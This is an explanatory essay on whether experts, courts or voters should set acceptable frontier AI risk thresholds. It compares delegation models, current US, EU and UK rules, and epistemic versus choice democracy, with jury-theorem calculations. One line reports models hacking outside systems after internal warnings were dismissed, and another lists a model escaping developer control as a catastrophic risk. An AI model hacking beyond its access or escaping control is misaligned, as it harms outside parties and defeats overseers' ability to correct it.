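# Should experts, courts or voters decide how much frontier AI risk to accept? Epistemic democracy versus choice democracy

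## What does it mean to delegate a decision about AI risk?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and outside researchers disagree about how dangerous these models are, and even people who agree about the danger may disagree about how much of it to accept in return for the benefits. Somebody has to settle both questions whenever a company wants to release a new model. Voters and the politicians they elect are the obvious candidates in a democracy, but most democracies already leave comparable decisions about medicines, interest rates and aircraft to expert bodies, which are public institutions whose members are appointed for their expertise rather than elected. Courts could also decide. Which of them should do so depends partly on whether the purpose of democracy is to reach correct decisions or to do what citizens choose.

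Suppose a company has built a new model and wants to release it. The government asks a group of experts to estimate the chance that, in any one year, the model will cause an accident that kills one million people. The lowest estimate is 1 in 100,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. Economists put the model's benefits at $50 billion a year. The average is 10 deaths a year on the lowest estimate and 1,000 on the highest, although an average is an odd way to describe a risk that causes no deaths in almost every year. Over ten years, the chance of the accident is about 1 in 10,000 on the lowest estimate and 1 in 100 on the highest. Should the company be allowed to release the model?

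### Five decisions in one release

A yes or no to that question rests on several decisions, and different people could take each of them.

Someone has to estimate how likely the accident is and how many people it would kill. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this stage risk analysis. They point out that unlikely but severe harms may have little or no past record, so analysts may have to rely on expert judgement. The hundredfold spread between estimates in the invented case is a disagreement at this stage.

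Someone also has to set the acceptable-risk threshold, the level of expected or possible harm above which an activity may not go ahead. An estimate of the accident's probability can't determine that level. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of explicit thresholds in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers or airlines, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Neither industry's thresholds carry over directly to the invented case, where the accident kills a million people at once. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of threshold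 at the planning stage, before anyone has analysed the risk. The order matters because a person who has already seen the estimate can fit the limit to it.

Frontier AI companies have often left this second decision vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the companies' safety policies, gave one company 3% for how it defined the risk it would tolerate. The company had committed to bringing risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level was. The assessors wanted a stated maximum, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

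Even with estimates and a threshold in hand, someone must judge whether the model meets the threshold, which includes deciding whose estimate to use and how much margin to leave for error. Suppose the threshold in the invented case is 1 in 10,000 a year. The lowest estimate puts the model's risk ten times below that, and the highest puts it ten times above. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover such things as tests that failed to reveal everything a model can do. The judgement is more than technical, because using the highest estimate may keep a safe and useful model off the market, while using the lowest may let a dangerous one on to it.

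The remaining two decisions come after release. If the model behaves in ways nobody predicted, someone needs emergency power to restrict it, halt its use or recall it. A legislature may be well suited to debating a threshold for six months, but it is badly placed to act within an hour. Later, someone has to review how the estimates held up, whether the threshold still makes sense, and whether those in charge used their powers properly. If the people who made the earlier decisions also carry out the review, they are judging their own work.

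A parliament can keep some of these decisions and delegate others. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) describes how this works with central banks in most countries. Politicians set the overarching goal, typically low inflation, and economists at the bank choose the interest rate that will achieve it. The European Central Bank (ECB), however, has a mandate to maintain price stability and also has discretion over what "price stability" means. An AI regulator with orders to prevent "unacceptable" risk would similarly hold the second decision as well as the third, whether or not legislators had meant to delegate it.

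### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means that the electorate or an elected body gives someone else decision-making power. How much power it gives varies a good deal.

Advice is the weakest form of delegation because it gives experts no formal power to decide. Christensen and colleagues note that during the coronavirus pandemic, governments in Belgium and the Netherlands were at times unwilling to adopt the radical measures experts called for, while those in Norway and Denmark chose stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists and expert authorities had recommended. Advisers can still have great influence, particularly where politicians have no firm views. But a minister who ignores them breaks no rule, and in the invented case could approve the release against the advice of every expert.

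A recommendation that its recipient must answer is somewhat stronger. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which guards the stability of the British financial system, has this power among others. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) explains how they differ. The committee may make recommendations to various public bodies, most of which have no legal duty to reply. But its recommendations to the two main financial regulators are "comply or explain": the regulator must act on them as soon as reasonably practical or tell the committee why it has not. In June 2014 the committee used this power to recommend that mortgage lenders make no more than 15% of their new home loans at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income, and both regulators acted on it. An AI committee with only this power could not stop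 the release in the invented case, but whoever went ahead would have to put their reasons on record.

The same committee can also issue directions, which bind the regulators. According to Bennett and colleagues, these directions can cover only tools that the Treasury has prescribed and Parliament has approved, such as limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. The committee therefore decides when and how strictly to apply tools that elected politicians have chosen.

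A binding decision can still be overridden. The Bank of England sets British interest rates, but under *Part II Monetary Policy* of the Bank of England Act (1998), the Treasury may give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must first consult the Bank's governor, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order within 28 days. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator block a model but let ministers release it anyway if they were willing to defend the decision in Parliament within the month. Emergency powers can thus shift decisions to experts, because they can act quickly, or back to elected politicians, because the stakes have become too high to leave to anyone else.

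Delegation goes furthest when a body makes binding decisions that no elected politician can overrule, as the ECB does when it sets interest rates. The bank's statute, quoted in a parliamentary answer in the Oireachtas (2013), the Irish legislature, forbids its decision-makers to "seek or take instructions" from European institutions, member state governments or any other body. The minister had been asked about publishing the minutes of the bank's Governing Council, and replied that it would be inappropriate to comment. The statute's rules have treaty status, so no single national parliament can repeal them. Constitutional court rulings are similarly final in countries where only a constitutional amendment can reverse them.

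### What insulation adds

The degree of delegation determines what happens to a decision after an expert body makes it, but not what can happen to the experts. A regulator whose rulings bind everyone, but whose head the president can dismiss at will, has a lot of power but little independence. Insulation is the set of rules that stop voters and elected politicians from changing a delegated decision or removing the people who made it.

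The ECB has most of the usual devices. Members of its Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reason to seek anyone's favour for reappointment. According to the ECB, they can be removed only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settles any dispute. The bank's budget is separate from the European Union's, so politicians cannot put pressure on it by withholding money. It has also deliberated in private. When the ECB (2004) widened public access to its documents, it kept the proceedings of its decision-making bodies confidential unless the body concerned chose to publish the outcome, on the ground that confidentiality protected the effectiveness of its decision-making. Unlike the other devices, confidentiality makes decisions harder for outsiders to review, because they cannot see how the members reached them.

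Recent American law treats delegation and insulation separately. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not restrict the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". The Commission can still issue binding regulations, decide cases and sue companies, but its members have lost their protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition".

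So if Congress created an AI commission with power to block the release in the invented case, it very likely could not protect the commissioners from removal. Congress could still use weaker safeguards. The Congressional Research Service mentions rules that require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before a commission can act. These rules make it harder for one party to control a commission, but they can also slow it down or stop it from acting at all.

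### Two views of what democracy is for

Whether delegating decisions about AI risk is compatible with democracy, or even good for it, depends on what democracy means. Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is valuable at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions, judged by a standard that does not depend on what voters want, such as justice, the common good or people's well-being. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) quotes an influential formulation by the philosopher Joshua Cohen, in which a vote expresses a belief about which policy is correct by such a standard, rather than a personal preference, and citizens adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

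Choice democracy is the view that a democratic decision is right when it fairly counts what citizens choose. Horn (2025) defends a strict version in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*. Horn holds that, regardless of how wise the outcome is, an election result is correct if the procedure was fair and appropriate and the tally accurate, and an individual vote is correct if the voter understood the rules and recorded what they wanted at the time. A broader, related idea is common in political science. Ingham (2013), for example, quotes Robert Dahl's description of democratic government as continuously responsive to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals".

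"Choice democracy" is not an established label. Horn uses "voluntarist", "aggregational" and "populist" interchangeably, and other writers speak of aggregative or preference-based democracy. The nearest source for the word "choice" is "Choice Voluntarism", a theory in Horn's earlier book, *Democratic Theory Naturalized* (2020). It holds that what makes people's lives go better is successful free choices, and Horn bases an account of voting on it.

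Suppose the invented case goes to a referendum and 60% of voters approve the release. An epistemic democrat can accept the result as binding and still ask whether the voters got it right. A choice democrat thinks that if the vote was fair and the count accurate, the decision cannot be democratically mistaken, even if it turns out to be a disaster. Both can agree that the accident has a probability and want voters to hear the best estimates before they vote. They disagree about whether a majority can be wrong about the release being acceptable, as it can be about the probability.

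Most epistemic democrats do not side with the experts. As Schwartzberg describes them, epistemic democrats defend the capacity of "the many" to decide correctly. Their arguments include Aristotle's comparison of a crowd's judgement to a feast with many contributors, and the jury theorem, a mathematical result about the reliability of large majorities. Even Horn, who suspects epistemic democrats of disdain for majority rule, grants that they have generally declared their support for democratic government. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, raises the worry that their view might nevertheless lead to the empowerment of "a wise elite". This would be epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, with less power or none for everybody else. A parliament that sets up an AI regulator it can later abolish has not created an epistocracy, since every citizen keeps an equal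 vote over who sits in parliament.

Epistemic democracy justifies giving an expert body binding power over the release only if four further premises hold. The experts must be more reliable than voters or their representatives on this particular decision. Those who appoint them must be able to tell who the real experts are. The experts must apply the public's standard of a good outcome instead of their own. Finally, being more reliable must give someone a claim to decide, which is a moral premise that a record of accurate forecasts cannot establish. A person might accept all four premises for estimating the chance of the accident but very few of them for setting the threshold.

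## Who decides now how much frontier AI risk is accepted?

As of December 2026, AI companies and the executive branches of governments make most decisions about frontier AI risk. Experts advise both, and several legislatures have told companies what they must publish. But none of the main American, European or British arrangements gives an independent expert body the final decision on whether a company may release a model.

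### Companies and their evaluators

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities each company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Their thresholds usually concern capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold for acceptable risk would have to limit the probability of a disaster. The company in the invented case could find that its model had crossed a capability threshold, add safeguards and release it without comparing the estimate of 1 in 1,000 with a stated limit.

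Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), internal safety advisers assess the risk but can only make a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

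OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can improve the risk estimates and the later review, and METR has already published criticism of Anthropic's risk report. But they do not set the company's risk threshold, and if they consider a release reckless, their main power is to object publicly.

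The White House has largely endorsed self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes it as requiring "four layers of controls and auditing". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits.

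The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed these dates with the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry create its own organisation to write safety and security standards. The companies would then set the standards jointly instead of separately. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute has instead asked the Senate for mandatory audits and for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

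### State laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, made frameworks a legal duty. Most of its obligations apply to developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

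Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The million deaths in the invented case far exceed the minimum, but the accident would count only if it were of a listed kind. The definition sets no limit on how likely such an accident may be. The developer decides what likelihood to accept, and the act requires only that its framework describe how it defines its thresholds and how it reviews its assessments before deployment. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

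SB 53 thus holds companies to their own promises. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The act does not let any official block a release or recall a model. Under the act, incident reports and assessments of the risks from models used inside the company are also exempt from California's public records law, so voters may never see some of the evidence they need to judge how well the act works.

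New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. Giving an expert office this power comes closer to delegating regulation to officials than anything in California's law, but companies still begin by setting their own thresholds. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, relies more on outside checks. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

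Elected governors did much to determine how strict these laws are. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In New York, Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In both cases, one elected branch of government thought another had asked too much of the companies, so the dispute was not between experts and voters.

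The federal executive may try to overrule the states as well. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that directs the Department of Justice and other agencies to act against state AI laws. Some Republican legislators had already tried and failed to get Congress to pass a moratorium on such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to preempt it.

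### Washington's voluntary framework

Federal review of new models rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, through a classified process, how advanced a model's hacking capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This threshold determines which models officials examine, but not how much risk officials may accept, and it covers only cyber capabilities. If the invented accident involved a biological weapon, the model might never qualify for review.

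The length of the review was a political choice. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which attributes the delay in signing it to industry pushback. Trump explained that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He was weighing a security benefit against harm to American competitiveness, and neither an expert body nor Congress decided for him.

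Formally, the companies can still refuse. The order describes the framework as voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. But ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the whole public lost access until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July.

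Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a licensing law. No rule required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not among the president's opponents, also calls the result an involuntary licensing regime. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

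Both accounts can be partly true, because a government can control releases without formally approving them. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the lack of limits on the president's discretion, which could let the government secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, similarly criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

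Voters can reward or punish a president's decisions only if they know about them, so secrecy weakens a reply that a choice democrat might make, that the president won an election and the experts did not. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. The organisation Protect Democracy has sued for information. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, so that developers can tell whether their models are under review.

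### Bills before Congress

Three bills would write federal control into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would test the models, and the government could block the model in the invented case, but there would be no binding federal safety standards to set in advance what chance of a million deaths was too high. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers, but developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does.

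The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would go further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of this would take 18 months to start, but the power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately.

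The SAFE AI Act would have the commerce secretary, rather than companies, set the threshold for acceptable risk. The president can dismiss the secretary at will, so the decision would not be insulated from elected politicians as the European Central Bank's decisions are. Supporters of expert rule might consider this a weakness, while others might consider it the bill's main attraction.

Companies are also trying to influence the legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which was later leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

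### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has powers that the American bills would create. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice gives them a way to show compliance. Developers that sign the code choose their own criteria for accepting risk and must justify them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

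In the invented case, the company would propose a threshold and the Commission could reject it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot restrict it. The Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Voters have only indirect control, since national governments nominate commissioners and the European Parliament approves them. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement about one AI model.

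Britain's AI Security Institute has many technical experts but little formal power. It is part of a government department and tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. When the government founded it in 2023, ministers said it would not be a regulator. The institute can estimate the risk in the invented case and warn ministers about it, but the company still sets the threshold and decides whether to release the model, unless the government finds some other legal power to intervene.

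### Where the five decisions sit

The table sets out the arrangements by decision. The column for the American bills describes proposals.

| | Company frameworks | State laws | US executive | US bills | EU | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate** | Company, some outside evaluators | Company | Company and agencies | Outside testers; government under SAFE AI | Company; AI Office can test | Company and institute |
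| **Threshold** | Company | Company | No published limit | Government under SAFE AI; none binding under FRONTIER | Company, subject to Commission | Company |
| **Release** | Company | Company | Company, under federal pressure | Government can block | Company, subject to Commission | Company |
| **Emergency** | Company | Company | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commission | No power of its own |
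| **Review** | Company, evaluators, auditors | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Executive, largely in secret | Regulator and Congress | Commission | Institute |
| **Who can overrule** | Company's board | Legislature, courts | President, Congress, courts | President, Congress, courts | Court of Justice | Ministers, Parliament |
| **Voters' route** | None as voters | State elections; initiatives in California | Federal elections | Federal elections | European and national elections | General elections |

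In the United States, companies or executive officials make all five decisions, and outside evaluators contribute to the first and the last. Companies set the threshold almost everywhere. Many experts take part, but they usually work for or report to someone who runs a company or a government.

Voters do not set the threshold now, so a case for expert rule needs more than evidence that experts judge AI risk better than voters do. The more relevant comparison is between a public expert body and a company that profits from the release, or a president who can act in secret. A choice democrat who objects that a new regulator would take power from the people needs to explain why the people have more power when OpenAI decides. If Congress let a regulator set the threshold but could overrule the regulator, voters would probably gain influence, because they elect Congress but not OpenAI's leaders.

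One could reasonably reply that a legislature that lets companies set their own limits has also made a choice, and that voters can replace the legislators who made it. California's lawmakers knew how to write a stricter law, because they had passed one a year earlier. On this view, elected politicians have delegated the decision to companies and can take it back, even though nobody described it as a delegation. This argument is stronger for California, which debated the matter openly, than for Congress, which has not passed any of the three bills. It is weakest for decisions that officials or companies keep secret.

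### What voters can change

Americans can't vote directly on any of the federal decisions, because the United States has no national referendum. They can change who sits in Congress, and after the November 2026 elections Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take control in January. But the president can veto a bill that limits his own discretion, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Their article, published in Transformer, mentions a poll the publication commissioned, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. That president won't take office until January 2029, while companies release several new models a year.

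Voters have different powers in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. All three elect their attorneys general, so voters can remove one who enforces the law badly at the next election. New York has no statewide initiative process for citizens to write laws themselves, and Illinois allows binding initiatives only on the structure and procedures of its legislature. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local voters cannot set a stricter limit.

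Californians can, however, put a statute on the state ballot by collecting enough signatures. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a joint AI initiative, but it was about protecting children who use chatbots and would not have let voters decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. An initiative on catastrophic risk could set a numerical limit or require state approval before a release. Unless the initiative allowed it, the legislature could not amend the limit without another public vote, so correcting a badly wrong limit could take until the next election.

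## Why would a believer in democracy hand AI risk decisions to experts?

Suppose Californians voted on a limit for catastrophic AI risk and chose 1 in 1,000 a year. The company in the invented case could then release its model even if the highest risk estimate were correct. An epistemic democrat would ask whether voters were likely to choose a good limit, and whether another procedure would have been more likely to. If a panel of experts would choose better, someone who believes firmly in democracy might conclude that the panel should decide.

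### From good results to delegation

The argument for delegation begins with the claim that some answers about AI risk are better than others, whatever voters think of them. This is easy to accept about the chance of an accident, which doesn't fall because a majority believes it is low. The claim is more controversial when applied to what we should do, but the argument assumes very little moral truth. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) asks readers to accept only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Some people reject even this minimal kind of truth in politics, but *Authority and Expertise* warns that such scepticism has a serious drawback. A sceptic who thinks no political decision is better than any other can't call it a mistake to release a model that kills a million people and benefits nobody.

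Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* describes a modest version of epistemic democracy that judges procedures by how well they avoid disasters, rather than by whether they find the best answer. People who disagree about the ideal health service can still agree that one without doctors is bad. Hannon quotes Estlund's list of "primary bads", which includes war, famine, epidemic and genocide. An accident that kills a million people surely belongs on that list, but agreeing that it does doesn't settle whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident in return for $50 billion a year.

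If some answers are better than others, it seems natural to judge institutions partly by how often they reach the better ones. Estlund supports this with a thought experiment. If democracy's only merit were that everyone has an equal chance to influence the result, a coin flip would do just as well and cost much less, since everyone would have the same chance of influencing it, zero. But hardly anyone would let a coin decide whether to release the model. Estlund concludes that we value voting partly because we expect people's views to be at least a little more intelligent than a coin flip. A choice democrat can reply that a vote also depends on what citizens choose, which a coin flip doesn't. So the thought experiment refutes the idea that fairness is enough, but not choice democracy.

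The argument also applies only to questions that a competent panel can answer better than the public. Hannon discusses an example from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, in which a town's decision to build a bridge depends only on whether it would be stable. The town engineer can work this out, so a vote would be pointless and dangerous. Some questions about frontier AI are similar, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Whether to release the model is different, because that also depends on how much the benefits are worth and who would bear the risk.

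Chirat and Hédoin (2024), in *Democracy, Epistocracy and Hybrid decision-making*, propose scoring each issue by its "information specificity", which rises with the amount of information a person needs to decide well and with how technical that information is. A higher score strengthens the case for leaving the issue to the well informed. The score falls as uncertainty rises, by which they mean ignorance that research cannot remove, because experts have no advantage if nobody can know anything useful about an issue. AI risk is hard to score because it can be highly technical and deeply uncertain at once. The results of a laboratory test might score high, while the chance of a disaster that has never happened might score low, even though the same people would work on both.

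Chirat and Hédoin then choose the procedure with the lowest total cost, counting bad outcomes, the search for information, time spent deliberating, and the exclusion of citizens from the decision. Counting exclusion is a concession to democracy, but it still allows a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh exclusion, which many choice democrats would not accept.

An epistemic democrat who accepts all these steps would conclude that a democracy may delegate the questions on which experts do better. It does not follow that the democracy should delegate every related question or make the delegation permanent.

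### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, can be used to calculate how much better than voters the experts would have to be, under strict assumptions. The theorem assumes that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote. Each member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of voting for the correct option. The members' chances of being right are also independent, so learning that one member is right does not change the probability that another is. Under majority rule, the group's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as its (odd) size grows.

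For a group of *n* members, where *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Suppose nine experts each have a 0.7 chance of correctly judging whether the model's annual risk is below 1 in 10,000. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7^5 × 0.3^4, or about 17%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives a 90% chance that the majority is right, compared with 70% for a single expert.

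If 10,001 voters answer the same question, each with a 0.51 chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. That beats the panel, which only about 4,100 such voters would match. But if each voter's chance is 0.49, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. In an electorate of ten million, the majority is nearly certain to be right at 0.501 and nearly certain to be wrong at 0.499. For a real electorate, then, the result depends almost entirely on whether voters' chances of being right are above or below one half.

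Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,000 people each have a 51% chance of being right, their majority vote has only about a 73% chance of being right. Estlund describes it as almost certain to be right, but he doesn't rely on the theorem. Political choices often involve more than two options, and people can easily do worse than chance. Someone with systematically racist views, for example, may be wrong about race nearly every time.

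Independence is just as doubtful as competence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their mistakes can still be correlated if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Suppose nine experts all rely on the same safety test, which is misleading in one case out of five. Each expert has an 80% chance of being right when the test is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading. Each is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of the panel is right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% if their judgments were independent, and a panel of a thousand would do no better.

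The same thing happens to voters who all follow news coverage that is misleading in one case out of five. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right when the coverage is sound and a 35% chance when it is misleading, each is still right 51% of the time, but the majority's reliability also drops to 80%.

| Group | Each member right | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared source misleading one time in five |
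|---|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 10,001 voters | 51% | 98% | 80% |

In both groups, the majority is right about as often as its shared source is accurate. The experts' greater individual skill and the voters' greater numbers no longer help. Choosing between the groups would require knowing whether the experts' tests mislead them less often than the news misleads the public.

Treating the shared evidence as fixed might make voters' remaining errors independent, but when that evidence is misleading, most voters would be wrong, so the theorem's competence assumption would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the independence and competence assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) instead proved a theorem with weaker premises, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. This result is more believable,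 but it only compares groups of different sizes from the same population. It can support enlarging an expert panel or an electorate, but it can't show that an electorate beats a panel whose members know more.

### Why Landemore trusts the many

People usually reason this way to defend democracy against experts. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that a group's intelligence depends not only on its members' ability but also on their "cognitive diversity", the variety of ways in which they picture a problem, look for solutions and predict what will happen. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that differences between people's predictions can make up for individual mistakes.

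If a group's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and errors are squared, the following is always true:

group's error = members' average error − spread of their predictions

Suppose there will be 20 serious AI incidents next year. Three similar experts predict 14, 15 and 16, while two very different laypeople predict 10 and 28. Individually, the experts are off by an average of 5 and the laypeople by 9. But the laypeople's average prediction is 19, which is closer than the experts' 15, because one layperson guessed too low and the other too high. If the laypeople had guessed 28 and 35, their predictions would still have differed, but both would have been too high, so the errors wouldn't have cancelled out. Their average would have been 31.5, much further off than the experts'.

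Landemore thinks diversity matters even more when people discuss a problem, because a group can then discard bad ideas instead of averaging them. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one dissenting juror starts a discussion that leads the whole jury to change its mind. Hannon cites experiments with a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, which about 15% of people solve alone and up to 80% solve after discussing it in groups. But experts can discuss things too, so this is evidence for deliberation more than for letting the public decide.

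The argument from diversity supports democracy because the simplest way to add diversity is to add people. Experts who went to the same schools and work in the same trade tend to think alike, so selecting the most able people may reduce a group's diversity more than it raises its ability. Since millions of people can't deliberate together, Landemore would choose representatives by lottery, which preserves the population's diversity better than elections do. Her view therefore supports a body of randomly selected citizens more than a referendum on the acceptable-risk threshold. Chirat and Hédoin point out that Jason Brennan, a prominent defender of epistocracy, also relies on deliberation among randomly selected citizens, so the two sides are closer in practice than their theories suggest.

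Landemore does allow exceptions. She cites the sophist Protagoras, who observed that the Athenians shouted down everyone but carpenters and engineers when they were building a warship, but let anyone speak about the general direction of the city. Landemore takes this to mean that on some political questions, the only experts anyone can identify in advance are the group as a whole.

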